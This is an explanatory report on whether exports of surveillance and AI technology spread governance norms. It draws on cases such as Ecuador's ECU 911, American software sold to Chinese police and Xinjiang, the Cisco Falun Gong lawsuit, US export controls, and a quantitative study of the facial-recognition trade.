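# Technology exports as a channel for spreading AI governance norms between states

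## How a technology sale can carry rules and habits of government

Governments buy much of their digital equipment from abroad, including telephone networks, data centres, police cameras with software that searches their footage and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since the late 2010s, political scientists and lawyers have asked whether these purchases also spread norms, meaning shared expectations about what a state, an agency or a company may properly do. Most of the argument concerns China and surveillance. One side holds that governments that buy Chinese police technology also adopt Chinese habits of rule, a claim known as "digital authoritarianism". The other holds that they buy it for purposes they already had. The same question arises for AI safety, since a state that sells advanced chips or models could in principle also spread expectations about how buyers test,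 secure and restrict them.

### From an oil-backed loan to a control room in Quito

One of the most disputed purchases began in 2008, when Ecuadorian officials visited the "smart city" system that Beijing used during the Olympics, while a government commission studied similar projects in Argentina, Brazil, England, Spain and the United States. China offered to finance a version adapted for Ecuador, on condition that a state-owned company, China National Electronics Import & Export Corporation (CEIEC), build it. *La cooperación entre Ecuador y China en tecnologías de seguridad* (Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane, 2023) reconstructs this history from documents and interviews with five current and former officials, three of whom had helped run the system.

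The money came from the China Development Bank, a state lender. According to AidData's *CDB provides $240 million loan to set up security service ECU 911*, an entry in a database of Chinese state finance, it was probably part of a larger eight-year credit from 2011, at 7.159 per cent interest. As security, Ecuador's state oil company had to sell PetroChina at least 72,000 barrels of oil a day for the life of the credit. PetroChina paid into an account at the bank, where Ecuador had to keep 130 per cent of the next repayment. None of the terms AidData lists concerns how Ecuador could use the cameras.

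President Rafael Correa opened the first ECU 911 centre, near Guayaquil, in February 2012, and the command centre in Quito followed that December. By 2016 the system had 16 centres and about 4,600 cameras. Its staff answer a single emergency number, and dispatchers from several agencies watch live footage and send police or ambulances. The system received about 62 million calls between 2012 and 2016, about 10 million of them for emergencies that needed a response.

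Suppliers sell packages of this kind as "safe cities". *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) describes their core as a software platform that pulls together data from street cameras, face and number-plate recognition, criminal records and other government databases, and sends it to one or more command centres. Different companies often supply the parts. In Ecuador, CEIEC wrote the integrating software, the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei supplied many of the cameras, and the American firm Hewlett-Packard provided data storage.

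Ecuador's intelligence agency, Senain, could also watch the ECU 911 camera feeds, although it had claimed it could not. In The New York Times' *In a Secret Bunker in the Andes*, the newspaper's video journalist recalls trying what looked like a light switch during a visit to interview the agency's head in a bunker outside Quito. The frosted glass wall behind the intelligence chief turned clear, revealing officers in the next room watching screens, some of which showed ECU 911 feeds.

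Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane dispute the newspaper's reading. An intelligence official told them that the agency had access but seldom used it, because street footage yielded nothing strategic, and that it relied on IBM's Watson software for daily analysis. They add that the reporting took place under a new president, Lenín Moreno, who was in open conflict with Correa, and that the reporters consulted nobody from Correa's side. That criticism is fair, but an intelligence agency's own account of how rarely it used the footage is weak evidence. In both accounts, the agency had access, and neither mentions a Chinese company or official asking for it.

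### Capability, practice, law and norm

A sale like this one might bring four things. A capability is something new the buyer can do, such as watching thousands of streets from a few rooms. A practice is what an agency does with the system, whether or not any rule supports it. A law is a binding written rule. A norm is an expectation, written or unwritten, about what is proper.

In Ecuador the capability came mostly from China, although its size is open to doubt. According to official statistics, the system had cut crime by 11.8 per cent by January 2018, but TechNode's *China faces criticism for surveillance systems sold to Ecuador* (2019), a summary of the main New York Times investigation, reports that there were too few cameras and too few staff to watch them. The designers copied British practices for video surveillance and American practices for emergency calls, and in 2014 Britain's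 College of Policing sent specialists to train the operators. The Ecuadorian institutions that shared the system drafted the written rules, a chain of custody for video and a confidentiality protocol for calls, when the country still had no data protection law.

The best clue about norms is the frosted glass that hid the intelligence agency's live feed. The agency presumably expected people to object to the feed. If so, Ecuador had acquired the practice of giving an intelligence agency access to live feeds without a public norm that permitted it.

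The sequence was different in Pakistan, where a police authority adopted data rules before the country had a national data protection law. Huawei completed a police command centre in Lahore in January 2018, with more than 8,000 cameras and other sensors. The British engineering firm Arup consulted on the project. Ahmed (2021), in *The Promise and Peril of "Safe City" Initiatives in Pakistan*, found that the centre was used for routine traffic enforcement, issuing 1.98 million electronic fines in 2020. The police authority had adopted data regulations in 2016 and fuller privacy procedures in 2020, but the national data protection bill was still under review in March 2021.

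### Five routes

Product defaults are the least visible way to spread norms. A surveillance platform comes with settings for how long it keeps footage, who may search it and whether it logs the searches, and an agency that leaves them unchanged adopts rules that someone else chose. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that Asian governments may find their norms for AI surveillance already fixed "in technical systems, software defaults, and procurement contracts".

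This worry has an older philosophical basis in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, where Winner (1980) argued that objects can have political qualities in two ways. First, people may design a thing so that it settles a dispute or shuts somebody out. His best-known example is the low bridges on Long Island, New York, which kept buses, and therefore the poor and Black residents who depended on them, away from a public beach. Second, a technology may require a particular form of authority, as the atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command, or fit one unusually well. The standard reply is that only the social system around a technology matters. Winner granted that this has "an obvious wisdom" and corrects naive determinism, but he thought it left out what the object itself contributes.

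Connecting a safe city's camera network to many agencies is a design decision rather than a requirement of the technology. Once the connection exists, adding a screen in an intelligence bunker is easy. The decision is not necessarily a Chinese one. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used by authorities in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It identifies features that recur across democracies and autocracies and help officials escape restraint, including pooled administrative data and human checks that users ignore. All six systems were of a kind already associated with authoritarian practice, so the comparison cannot show that these features cause abuse, but it does weaken the assumption that a harmful default must reflect the country a system comes from.

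Contracts and loans bind a buyer more openly. Ecuador's financing determined who would build the system. In the Philippines, China's Eximbank provided 19.11 billion of the 20.31 billion pesos for a 2018 agreement covering 12,000 cameras. The agreement set targets of 15 per cent less crime and a 25 per cent improvement in response time, and such targets can influence what a police force counts as success. Buyers can also add their own terms. When Maltese citizens objected to facial recognition in a Huawei project, its director announced that the data would stay in Malta and that Huawei would have no direct access, even for technical support. The United States also attaches conditions. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane cite a 2021 agreement in which it granted Ecuador a $3.5 billion loan on condition that Ecuador keep Huawei's fifth-generation mobile equipment out of its market.

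Training and maintenance continue after delivery. A few Ecuadorian technicians trained in China and taught their colleagues, but the interviewed officials insisted that the courses covered only operation. Ecuador depended on CEIEC more for maintenance. The company handed over its source code, but the Ecuadorians never altered it and instead asked CEIEC's engineers to make changes. When the support contract ended in December 2018, officials refused to renew it at a price they considered unreasonable. They could then upgrade the system only by replacing all of the equipment. Autonomía Digital's *The Impact of China's Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026) criticizes closed protocols and conditional maintenance. In Lahore, nearly half the cameras stopped working during a dispute with Huawei. Such dependence gives a supplier leverage that it could use to press a norm on its customer, though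 in Ecuador CEIEC seems to have used it to ask for more money.

Technical standards, the written specifications that let products from different makers work together, reach buyers who never negotiate with the standard's author. *The Beijing Effect* (Erie and Streinz, 2021) points out that a company exports a standard whenever it exports equipment built to it, with or without international approval. Approval still helps a standard spread. Standards issued by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, bind nobody until a government or purchaser adopts them, but countries without the staff to write their own often do. In 2019 the Financial Times reported from leaked documents that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. Critics objected that such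 drafts strayed from technical formats into policy. The two are hard to separate. If a standard reserved a data field for a person's ethnicity, every conforming system would be ready to sort people by it, whatever the buyer intended.

When a product needs an export licence, the exporting state can also attach conditions to the sale. Officials may refuse the licence, or grant it only if the buyer accepts limits on who uses the product and for what. Some forty states coordinate their lists of controlled goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which gives officials a common starting point. The conditions put the exporting government's expectations in writing, and it can enforce them by withholding spare parts or the next shipment.

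### The Digital Silk Road and the Beijing effect

China's government groups many Chinese companies' foreign projects under the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme to build and finance infrastructure abroad. It includes fibre-optic cables, mobile networks, data centres and safe cities. LeidenAsiaCentre's *China's Digital Silk Road* (2021) traces the idea to a March 2015 white paper, which called it the "Information Silk Road", and reports that it became more widely known with the first Belt and Road Forum in May 2017. ECU 911 was therefore running before the programme had a name, and Ecuador joined the Belt and Road only in 2018.

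Carrozza (2025), in *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road*, found that official Chinese-language texts present the programme as a vehicle for "cyber sovereignty", the doctrine that each state should control the internet within its borders. However, Erie and Streinz found that the agreements are mostly non-binding memoranda, many of them unpublished, and that the general framework does not oblige any partner to govern data in a particular way.

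To explain how China could influence other countries' rules, Erie and Streinz contrast its influence with the "Brussels effect", legal scholar Anu Bradford's theory of how European Union rules spread through companies. The EU has a large market, strict rules and the capacity to enforce them, and companies cannot avoid those rules by moving, because the protected consumers stay where they are. If a company also finds it cheaper to run one version of its product than several, it will apply the European rule everywhere. Violating the EU's data protection regulation can cost a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Facebook first moved non-European users' data out of the regulation's reach, then offered users everywhere settings that complied with it, though not as the default.

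Chinese data law applies by territory, so a foreign company can obey it inside China and behave differently elsewhere, as Apple did when it placed Chinese users' iCloud accounts in data centres run by a Chinese partner. The "Beijing effect" works through governments instead. Some admire how China combines state control over data with a booming digital economy, and imitate it without being asked. Erie and Streinz consider this the main driver. Many governments also want networks and data centres, which Chinese companies supply. China also promotes its approach through diplomacy in internet and standards bodies.

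Erie and Streinz offer this account to replace the idea of digital authoritarianism, which they think rests on three bad assumptions: that scholars agree on what the "China model" is, that non-democratic states are interchangeable, and that borrowing runs one way. They also warn that a government that buys Chinese infrastructure to gain "data sovereignty", meaning control over the data within its borders, ends up relying on companies that answer in varying degrees to the Chinese Communist Party. In Pakistan, where they did fieldwork between 2017 and 2020, safe-city networks were designed for policing and traffic, but the army and the intelligence services used them for their own purposes.

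The concept covers imitation, purchasing, diplomacy and standard-setting, which is so broad that almost any country that buys Chinese networks and then tightens its control of data seems to confirm it. Some buyers may have wanted more control anyway. Pakistan's security services, for instance, would very likely have wanted more footage without China's example.

### Supplier push and buyer demand

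The best-known early survey of the trade is an index that Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published in 2019 with his paper *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*. Using public records and press reports on 176 countries, he found that at least 75 used AI for surveillance. The Associated Press noted at the time that the buyers included the United States and France as well as autocracies, and that Chinese companies led by Huawei and Hikvision supplied much of the technology. Japan's NEC and America's IBM also sold it.

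The index is an imprecise snapshot. A year earlier, the advocacy group Freedom House had found Chinese AI surveillance technology in 18 of the 65 countries it examined; Feldstein found it in 47 of the same 65. He warned that secrecy made it almost impossible to tie a given system to a specific year, so part of the increase may reflect better searching. IPVM, a publication that covers the video surveillance industry, objected in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that he had underestimated Hikvision. Greitens counted only integrated police platforms, not simple camera purchases, and still found Chinese platforms in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019.

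There are two competing explanations for the spread of these systems. On the supplier-push view, the Chinese government and Chinese companies promote them, with cheap loans where necessary, to gain influence or to make the world more comfortable for China's form of government. On the buyer-demand view, ministers and mayors seek a remedy for crime or disorder and choose the seller who offers financing and a finished product. Huawei tailors its marketing to local demand, emphasizing extremism in the Middle East, crime in Latin America and data management in Europe.

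Greitens found that countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt its platforms, as the push explanation predicts, and so were countries with high crime rates, as the demand explanation predicts. A country's level of democracy made little difference. These are correlations across countries, and both push and demand can shape a single sale. In Ecuador, demand explains why officials toured half a dozen countries in search of a system, and push explains why CEIEC got the contract.

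### Four questions for any case

Establishing whether a sale also transferred a norm requires looking at what changed in the buyer's country, because knowing which side wanted the sale more does not settle the matter. Four questions cover most of what needs checking.

1. Did the practice exist before the sale? Quito already had 136 public cameras in 2008, so ECU 911 enlarged a habit that the city had begun on its own. Equipment that makes an old practice cheaper may do great harm without altering anyone's idea of what is proper.

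2. Did law or procedure change afterwards? A new rule is better evidence than a new camera, since officials had to draft it and defend it. The timing alone proves little, because a government that plans to extend surveillance may buy the tools and rewrite the rules as parts of one project.

3. Does the change resemble the supplier's own system? Ecuador's camera operators worked by British methods on Chinese equipment, which counts against a transfer of Chinese practice. Resemblance can mislead as well, when two governments with similar aims arrive separately at similar rules.

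4. Would another supplier have brought the same result? In Ciudad Juárez, on Mexico's border with the United States, analysts in a state command centre watch live feeds on a platform that links thousands of cameras. Type Investigations' *A Mexican Surveillance Giant You've Never Heard Of* (2026) describes the room, which looks much like the one in Quito. The supplier is Mexican.

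## American suppliers and China's police surveillance systems

Before Chinese companies sold camera networks abroad, China's police bought much of their equipment from the United States. Because a democracy was selling to China, this trade also tests the claim that technology exports spread the political norms of their makers. If the claim is right, the American equipment should have come with some restraint on the police, such as a log of searches or a rule about whom they could watch.

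The Associated Press (AP) published the fullest account of the trade in September 2025. Its main article, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), concludes that American companies to a large degree designed and built the Chinese system. The reporters interviewed more than 100 people and used leaked emails and databases from Landasoft, a Shanghai surveillance company, as well as classified government blueprints that a whistleblower took out of China. According to *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role*, they also had over 4,000 procurement bids, many for foreign technology that Chinese police bought. The evidence is strongest on what companies advertised and what police bought. It is weaker on how much of the overall design was American, because that claim relies heavily on blueprints for IBM's work with one Chinese contractor.

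### The Golden Shield

The Chinese government began planning the Golden Shield, a project to digitize its police, soon after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. The project grew to include internet censorship and national police databases. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American companies sold software to the U.S. government that they said would find terrorists by connecting scattered records, and they saw China as a second market. IBM, Cisco and Oracle won orders for the Golden Shield.

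One early target was Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Communist Party outlawed in 1999. In documents leaked to the press in 2008, Cisco treated the Golden Shield as a sales opportunity and quoted a Chinese official who called Falun Gong an "evil cult". In a presentation from the same year, Cisco claimed its products could identify over 90 per cent of Falun Gong material on the web.

While Congress was questioning Cisco, IBM was working on the project's second phase with Huadi, a state-owned subsidiary of China's biggest missile contractor. Huadi's 2009 blueprints provided for databases to track hundreds of thousands of people online, and included the phrase "Consolidate Communist Party rule". Huadi and IBM also worked on a counterterrorism system for the military and the secret police. IBM described any such dealings as "old, stale interactions" and said that it knew of no current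 abuse of the older systems and that any abuse would be outside its control.

### From IBM's i2 to the Xinjiang detention lists

The clearest case of an American product leading to a detention began with i2, software that helps police analysts find and display connections in their data. IBM acquired it in 2011 and licensed Landasoft to sell it in China. Leaked emails show sales to the Ministry of State Security and to police forces, including in Xinjiang, the far western region home to the mostly Muslim Uyghur minority.

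Landasoft then built its own product. One of the company's project managers wrote that the product was "developed based on i2", and other leaked records indicate that Landasoft had copied IBM's software. Landasoft signed contracts with the Xinjiang police in autumn 2015, and its software later powered the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which selected people for investigation during the mass detentions that began in late 2016.

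The platform combined information from a central police database into a file on each person and attached labels such as "studied abroad" or "went on pilgrimage". Officials questioned the people it flagged, calculated risk scores and decided whom to detain. In one week of 2017 it marked 24,412 people as suspicious, and the police detained most of them. Parida Qabylqai, an ethnic Kazakh pharmacist, was sent to a camp in 2018 after the system flagged her for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. The software was also unreliable. Landasoft's engineers once rushed to fix a bug so that the authorities could release hundreds of people the software had classed as high-risk. Officers were nevertheless told that "computers cannot lie", according to Nureli Abliz, an engineer who worked for the Xinjiang government.

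IBM responds that it ended its relationship with Landasoft in 2014, has barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and has no record of selling i2 to the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau. If those dates are right, IBM ended the relationship before Landasoft won the contracts for the new platform. But doing so did not get the software back, and Landasoft had spent years selling i2 to police, knew what they wanted from it, and no longer needed IBM's permission to supply it.

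### Maps, databases and hard drives

Other general-purpose products became police tools when they were linked to a blacklist. The Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation* reports that IBM, Oracle and Esri, the maker of the mapping program ArcGIS, sold software worth hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2009 for a national police mapping system. In 2013 Hewlett-Packard said it had sold "digital fencing" to Chinese police. Such systems alert officers when a Uyghur, a Tibetan or a dissident on a watch list leaves a permitted province, county or even village. Esri denied involvement, and HP did not respond. In 2020 the United States placed narrow limits on exports of this kind of mapping software to China.

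These applications ran on databases and server software from Oracle and Microsoft, and cloud software from VMware, all products that a bank or a hospital could have used. Engineers told the AP that Xinjiang's authorities preferred Chinese hardware but could not replace the foreign software, because it performed better and worked with the American systems they already had. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that it "knowingly sold technology to the military or police" for updates to the Golden Shield.

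IBM worked with Huadi to design tools for police, while Oracle's database was an ordinary product that police repurposed. Many sales fall between these two cases because of how the sellers marketed their goods. In 2019 Dell advertised a laptop, made with the Chinese surveillance firm Yitu, that offered "all-race recognition". Seagate promoted hard drives as "tailor made" for video systems that help police control "key persons", the official term for people on a blacklist. Hard drives are general products, but Seagate had adapted these to surveillance and knew who would use them.

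The DNA kits sold by the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher Scientific are harder to classify. Until the AP contacted the company in August 2025, its website described the kits as designed for the Chinese population, including "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans". Thermo Fisher replied that the kits work across populations and cannot distinguish between ethnic groups. Even if that is true, the company was advertising to police forces interested in both minorities. In contrast, Landasoft opened cloud accounts with Microsoft and Amazon in 2018, using a self-service portal for Microsoft's. A provider may know almost nothing about a customer who signs up that way. Amazon said that Landasoft used its service only briefly and lightly, and not for the Xinjiang software.

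A company's responsibility is better judged by what it knew and what it did next than by the type of product it sold. By that measure, some sellers of general-purpose products seem more responsible than their products alone would suggest. As late as 2022, years after the detentions had become widely known, Dell and its then subsidiary VMware sold storage and cloud software to police in Tibet and Xinjiang, or to organizations that supplied police there with data. Dell said it carries out "rigorous due diligence" on compliance with export controls.

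### Whether any limits came with the equipment

Kang describes no sale in which an American supplier restricted whom the police could track, or required them to obtain a warrant or record their searches. If anything, the suppliers adopted their buyers' expectations. IBM, Dell, Cisco and Seagate used Party phrases such as "stability maintenance" and "abnormal gatherings" in their sales material. IBM cited the deadly Xinjiang riots of July 2009 in a pamphlet for Chinese officials, under the promise "Prevent problems before they happen".

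American companies exported predictive policing, a technique that uses large collections of data to pick out people who might commit a crime or join a protest. A former Xinjiang police official told the AP, "These concepts all came from the West." Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations, who has studied the trade, said China's earlier capability was "close to zero". But Chinese officials set the aims. They had outlawed Falun Gong before Cisco won its Golden Shield contracts. After the 2009 riots, Xinjiang's government decided to merge police records with data from banks, railways and telephone companies, and it wanted information on suspects' relatives going back three generations.

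In the United States, restraints on such software come from courts, legislatures, the press and defence lawyers, which a vendor cannot supply with its product. China's equivalents were too weak to restrain its use. In June 2015 a judge ruled that local authorities had illegally seized the land of the Yang family, farmers in eastern China. Weeks later, police used the Golden Shield to identify human-rights lawyers and detained hundreds of them across the country. Officials then told the Yangs that the judgment was being overturned.

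American suppliers had some leverage because Chinese police could not easily replace their software and still needed maintenance contracts, many of them through third parties. The companies that acted ended sales. IBM suspended business with Huadi in 2019, and Thermo Fisher stopped selling in Xinjiang in 2021 and in Tibet in 2024. These decisions limited who could buy but left police free to use what they already had. An earlier refusal to sell would probably have slowed the surveillance system's growth without changing its purpose, but how much it would have achieved is uncertain. German, Japanese and Korean companies also sold to Chinese police, though on a much smaller scale, and Chinese companies have since replaced some of the American products.

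American law did little to limit sales of surveillance technology to Chinese police. After Tiananmen, the United States banned exports of military and police equipment to China, but the ban did not cover newer technologies or general products that police could adapt. Four lawyers told the AP that some of the sales might have violated at least the spirit of the export laws. The companies denied this. Raj Bhala, a trade law scholar at the University of Kansas, said the practices fell in "the kind of gray area that we put in exams" and that more facts were needed.

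### Falun Gong members sue Cisco

In 2011, members of Falun Gong tried to set a limit on American suppliers through the US courts by suing Cisco and two of its executives. They alleged that Cisco's engineers, working from the United States, had designed a system that analysed patterns of Falun Gong internet activity, identified individual believers and passed the results to authorities who then tortured them. They also alleged that Cisco's Chinese marketing had promised to tailor the system to the campaign against the movement.

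Cisco disputes the allegations and warned that the case could invite suits "merely for legal exports of off-the-shelf goods and services". The two sides disagreed over whether Cisco had built a tool for persecution or sold ordinary network equipment that the police then used for it. No trial settled the question. Cisco asked the courts to dismiss the case at the outset, so the judges had to assume that the allegations were true. The AP's documents give the allegations some support. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*, reports on presentations in which Cisco represented Falun Gong material as a "threat".

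The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners over wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". The statute gives courts jurisdiction but does not create a cause of action (a right to sue over a particular wrong). In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court had left judges a narrow power to create one. A plaintiff had to show that the international norm was definite and widely accepted, and the court had to judge that allowing the suit was prudent.

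The plaintiffs accused Cisco of aiding and abetting torture, not of torturing anyone itself. A federal appeals court in California allowed the claim in 2023. It found that international law clearly recognized this kind of liability, and that neither foreign policy nor deference to Congress was a reason to refuse the claim. Judge Morgan Christen dissented in part, because a verdict against Cisco would require a finding that the Chinese Communist Party and the police ministry had broken international law.

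The Supreme Court of the United States ruled for Cisco in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* on June 23, 2026. Cisco had not disputed that international law forbids aiding and abetting torture. It argued, with the American government's support, that judges should not create a right to sue over aiding and abetting. The Court went further, holding by six votes to three that judges may not create new causes of action under the statute for any violation of international norms. Since victims could not sue torturers under the statute, they could not sue anyone for aiding torture either.

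Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion relied on the separation of powers. Under the Court's recent decisions, judges must let Congress decide whether to create a right to sue if they can find even one sound reason why Congress might hesitate. Barrett found that two reasons apply to every such case: lawsuits risk harming foreign relations, and Congress has already passed a law on the subject, the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. She left undisturbed three offences that eighteenth-century lawyers recognized, which are piracy, violations of safe conduct and offences against ambassadors.

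One plaintiff, an American citizen, had also sued the two executives under the 1991 act, which lets victims sue anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. The Court held that this word does not cover people who only assist in it. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan, who dissented on the older statute, agreed with that result.

In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor disputed the majority's foreign-policy reasoning on the facts of the case. Congress and successive administrations had publicly condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, the defendant was an American company, and China had not filed a brief objecting to the suit, though it had done so in an earlier case. It is hard to see how this suit would have damaged relations more than those condemnations did. That argument does not address the majority's other reason, that Congress alone should decide who may sue.

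The decision removes most of the risk that foreign victims will sue other vendors in federal court for helping a government abuse people. That risk had come mainly from settlements, since, as the majority noted, few plaintiffs had won a final judgment under the statute but many more had obtained large settlements. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026), David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief for the plaintiffs, presents the ruling as an opening for companies to assist repression. The title goes further than the decision, since the Court did not find that Cisco had behaved properly, and Congress could still create a right to sue.

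Export law also still applies, although it did not prevent Cisco's sales to Chinese police. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group that supported Cisco, stresses that the Commerce Department's rules permitted those sales. The rules matter more after this ruling because they are the main remaining legal limit on what an American vendor may supply.

### The Entity List and the 2019 additions

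The Commerce Department had tightened its rules well before the Court's decision. Its Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that may receive controlled American items only with a licence. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. To add a name, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the organization is acting against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

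On October 9, 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* added 28 Chinese organizations for their part in the repression of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were public bodies: the regional Public Security Bureau, 18 local bureaus and a police college. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this appeared to be the first time the Commerce Department had used the list against companies over human-rights abuses that did not otherwise involve items subject to American export rules.

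Once an organization is listed, suppliers need a licence to provide it with any item covered by those rules, including ordinary parts that normally need none. The requirement applies whether the organization is the buyer, an intermediary or the final user. For the 28 organizations, Commerce said it would refuse applications by default but review a few categories case by case, such as equipment that protects against chemical agents. The rules can also cover goods made outside the United States with American technology. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a penalty of about $36 million against the German company Bosch, which had supplied German-made products to Huawei without the American licences required by a 2020 rule.

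The listings interrupted trade. Nvidia and Intel had worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add AI to their cameras, and stopped when the sanctions came. According to Kang, the wider flow of American technology to Chinese surveillance also slowed considerably from 2019. But the list covers only named companies, and unlisted buyers remained. Nvidia posted in 2022 that two other Chinese surveillance firms were using its chips, one of them to identify people by how they walk. Nvidia told the AP that those relationships had ended. Chinese procurement records show that Nvidia and Intel chips remain critical to police systems.

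The restrictions also had a gap for subsidiaries. In September 2025 Commerce extended them to companies at least half owned by listed organizations, then suspended the change until November 10, 2026, during trade negotiations with China.

Hikvision and Dahua could still sell cameras abroad after they were listed. A listing restricts what a company can obtain from American suppliers, so it can hurt foreign sales only indirectly, if the company cannot replace a component or if customers take the accusation seriously. China continued to export surveillance technology to countries including Iran and Russia, though that does not show how much business the eight listed companies gained or lost. The listings also gave the companies little reason to adopt an American norm, because Commerce applied a presumption of refusal and so would grant few licences to which it could attach conditions on use.

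### The proposal to control facial recognition

By July 2024, the Commerce Department had put 103 organizations on its Entity List for human-rights reasons. That month, its Bureau of Industry and Security also proposed controlling the technology itself. The proposed rule, *Export Administration Regulations* (2024), would have added facial recognition to the bureau's controls on police equipment. When the bureau reviews licence applications for police equipment, it considers whether the buyer might use the equipment to violate human rights. Since October 2020, it has applied the same test to items it controls for other reasons.

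The proposal covered systems and software for mass surveillance and crowd scanning. According to the National Law Review, exporters would have needed a licence for most countries. The draft exempted software that only detects a person or object, and systems that check one individual's identity to unlock a device or open a door. Airport face scanners were harder to classify. The bureau said it acted because governments could use the technology "to deploy repressive tactics at lower cost" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Unlike the Entity List, the rule would have applied before anyone had identified a buyer as an abuser.

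By mid-2026, Commerce had not finalized the facial recognition rule it proposed in 2024. A 2025 regulatory agenda, summarized in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, listed as withdrawn a proposed rule on items controlled "for crime control reasons". This is probably the same rule, although the entry does not mention facial recognition. The 2026 agenda, as described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, includes no facial recognition rule among the measures completed, planned or postponed. Commerce still planned a rule to restrict Americans' support for foreign military and intelligence services, which it had proposed alongside the facial recognition rule.

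## The world trade in facial recognition, 2008 to 2021

Ecuador's camera network and the American software in China's police databases are single cases, so they can't show whether some kinds of government are more likely to buy from China, or what usually happens in their countries afterwards. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied both questions by counting sales across the world in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025). They found that China sells facial recognition and related surveillance AI to more countries than any other exporter, and that autocracies and weak democracies are unusually likely to buy it from China, especially in years of unrest. They also found that elections got worse in the countries that did so. Their evidence on who sells to whom is strong, but there is much weaker evidence about how the purchases affected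 the buying countries.

### Counting the deals

Customs statistics have no category for AI, so the economists built their own record of sales. They began with the 1,300 sources in the bibliography of Steven Feldstein's 2019 index. Software extracted the exporting country, importing country, company and year from each source, and a research assistant found that only 313 of the sources described a real sale. The team then searched the websites of all the companies in the index and news about them, which brought the total to 1,377 deals. Because Feldstein set out to document surveillance states, his choice of companies may have been skewed. To correct for that, the economists ran the same search on 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in a financial database.

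The final record has 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing countries. China was the exporter in 250 of them and the United States in 215. The economists limited most of their analysis to the hundred largest economies. China sold to 83 of these and the United States to 57.

The deals vary widely, and include Huawei's safe city in Laos in 2015 and the security equipment that the German company Bosch supplied in 2018 for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. The record includes sales to private companies because governments often buy through local intermediaries. Each deal counts once, whatever its size, and the economists knew the price of only about 5 per cent of them. Among those, the median price was $22.5 million for Chinese contracts and $21.5 million for all others.

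The economists learned of these deals mostly from company announcements and the press. They checked 206 Google sources that their software had rejected and found only two missed deals, so the software sorted the sources well. But that check could not detect unannounced sales. American companies had more reason than Chinese ones to keep quiet about selling to an autocracy, although some publicized such sales, including one to Kuwait. The record probably omits much of the American trade with Chinese police, which the Associated Press traced through procurement bids and leaked emails.

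The record also stops in 2021. Later figures suggest China has kept its lead in at least some regions. According to China Observers, which publishes research on China's foreign relations, China supplied 51 per cent of Africa's imports of surveillance technology in 2023, compared with 22 per cent for the European Union and 3 to 5 per cent for the United States.

### China's export advantage

China exports a great deal of almost everything, so a count of deals is hard to interpret by itself. The economists therefore compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. If China sells both robots and facial recognition to Kenya, the facial recognition sale may show only that the two countries trade. But if China sells facial recognition to many more countries than its other exports would predict, the difference needs an explanation specific to that technology.

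They put the comparison into a regression, an equation that estimates how much each factor contributes to an outcome. In plain terms it reads:

Chance of a sale = β₀ + β₁ × (the exporter is China) + β₂ × (the technology is surveillance AI) + β₃ × (both are true) + controls + error

The outcome is 1 if an exporter sold a given technology to a given importer, and 0 otherwise. The controls include both countries' GDP and the distance between them. β₁ measures how China differs from other exporters in its sales of ordinary advanced technology. β₂ measures how other countries' sales of surveillance AI differ from their sales of ordinary advanced technology. β₃, the interaction term, is the gap between China's sales of surveillance AI and its sales of ordinary advanced technology, minus the same gap for the rest of the world.

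Suppose other exporters sell robots to 40 per cent of possible buyers and surveillance AI to 5 per cent, while China sells each to 80 per cent. The surveillance AI rate minus the robot rate is zero for China and minus 35 points for the others, so β₃ would be 35 points.

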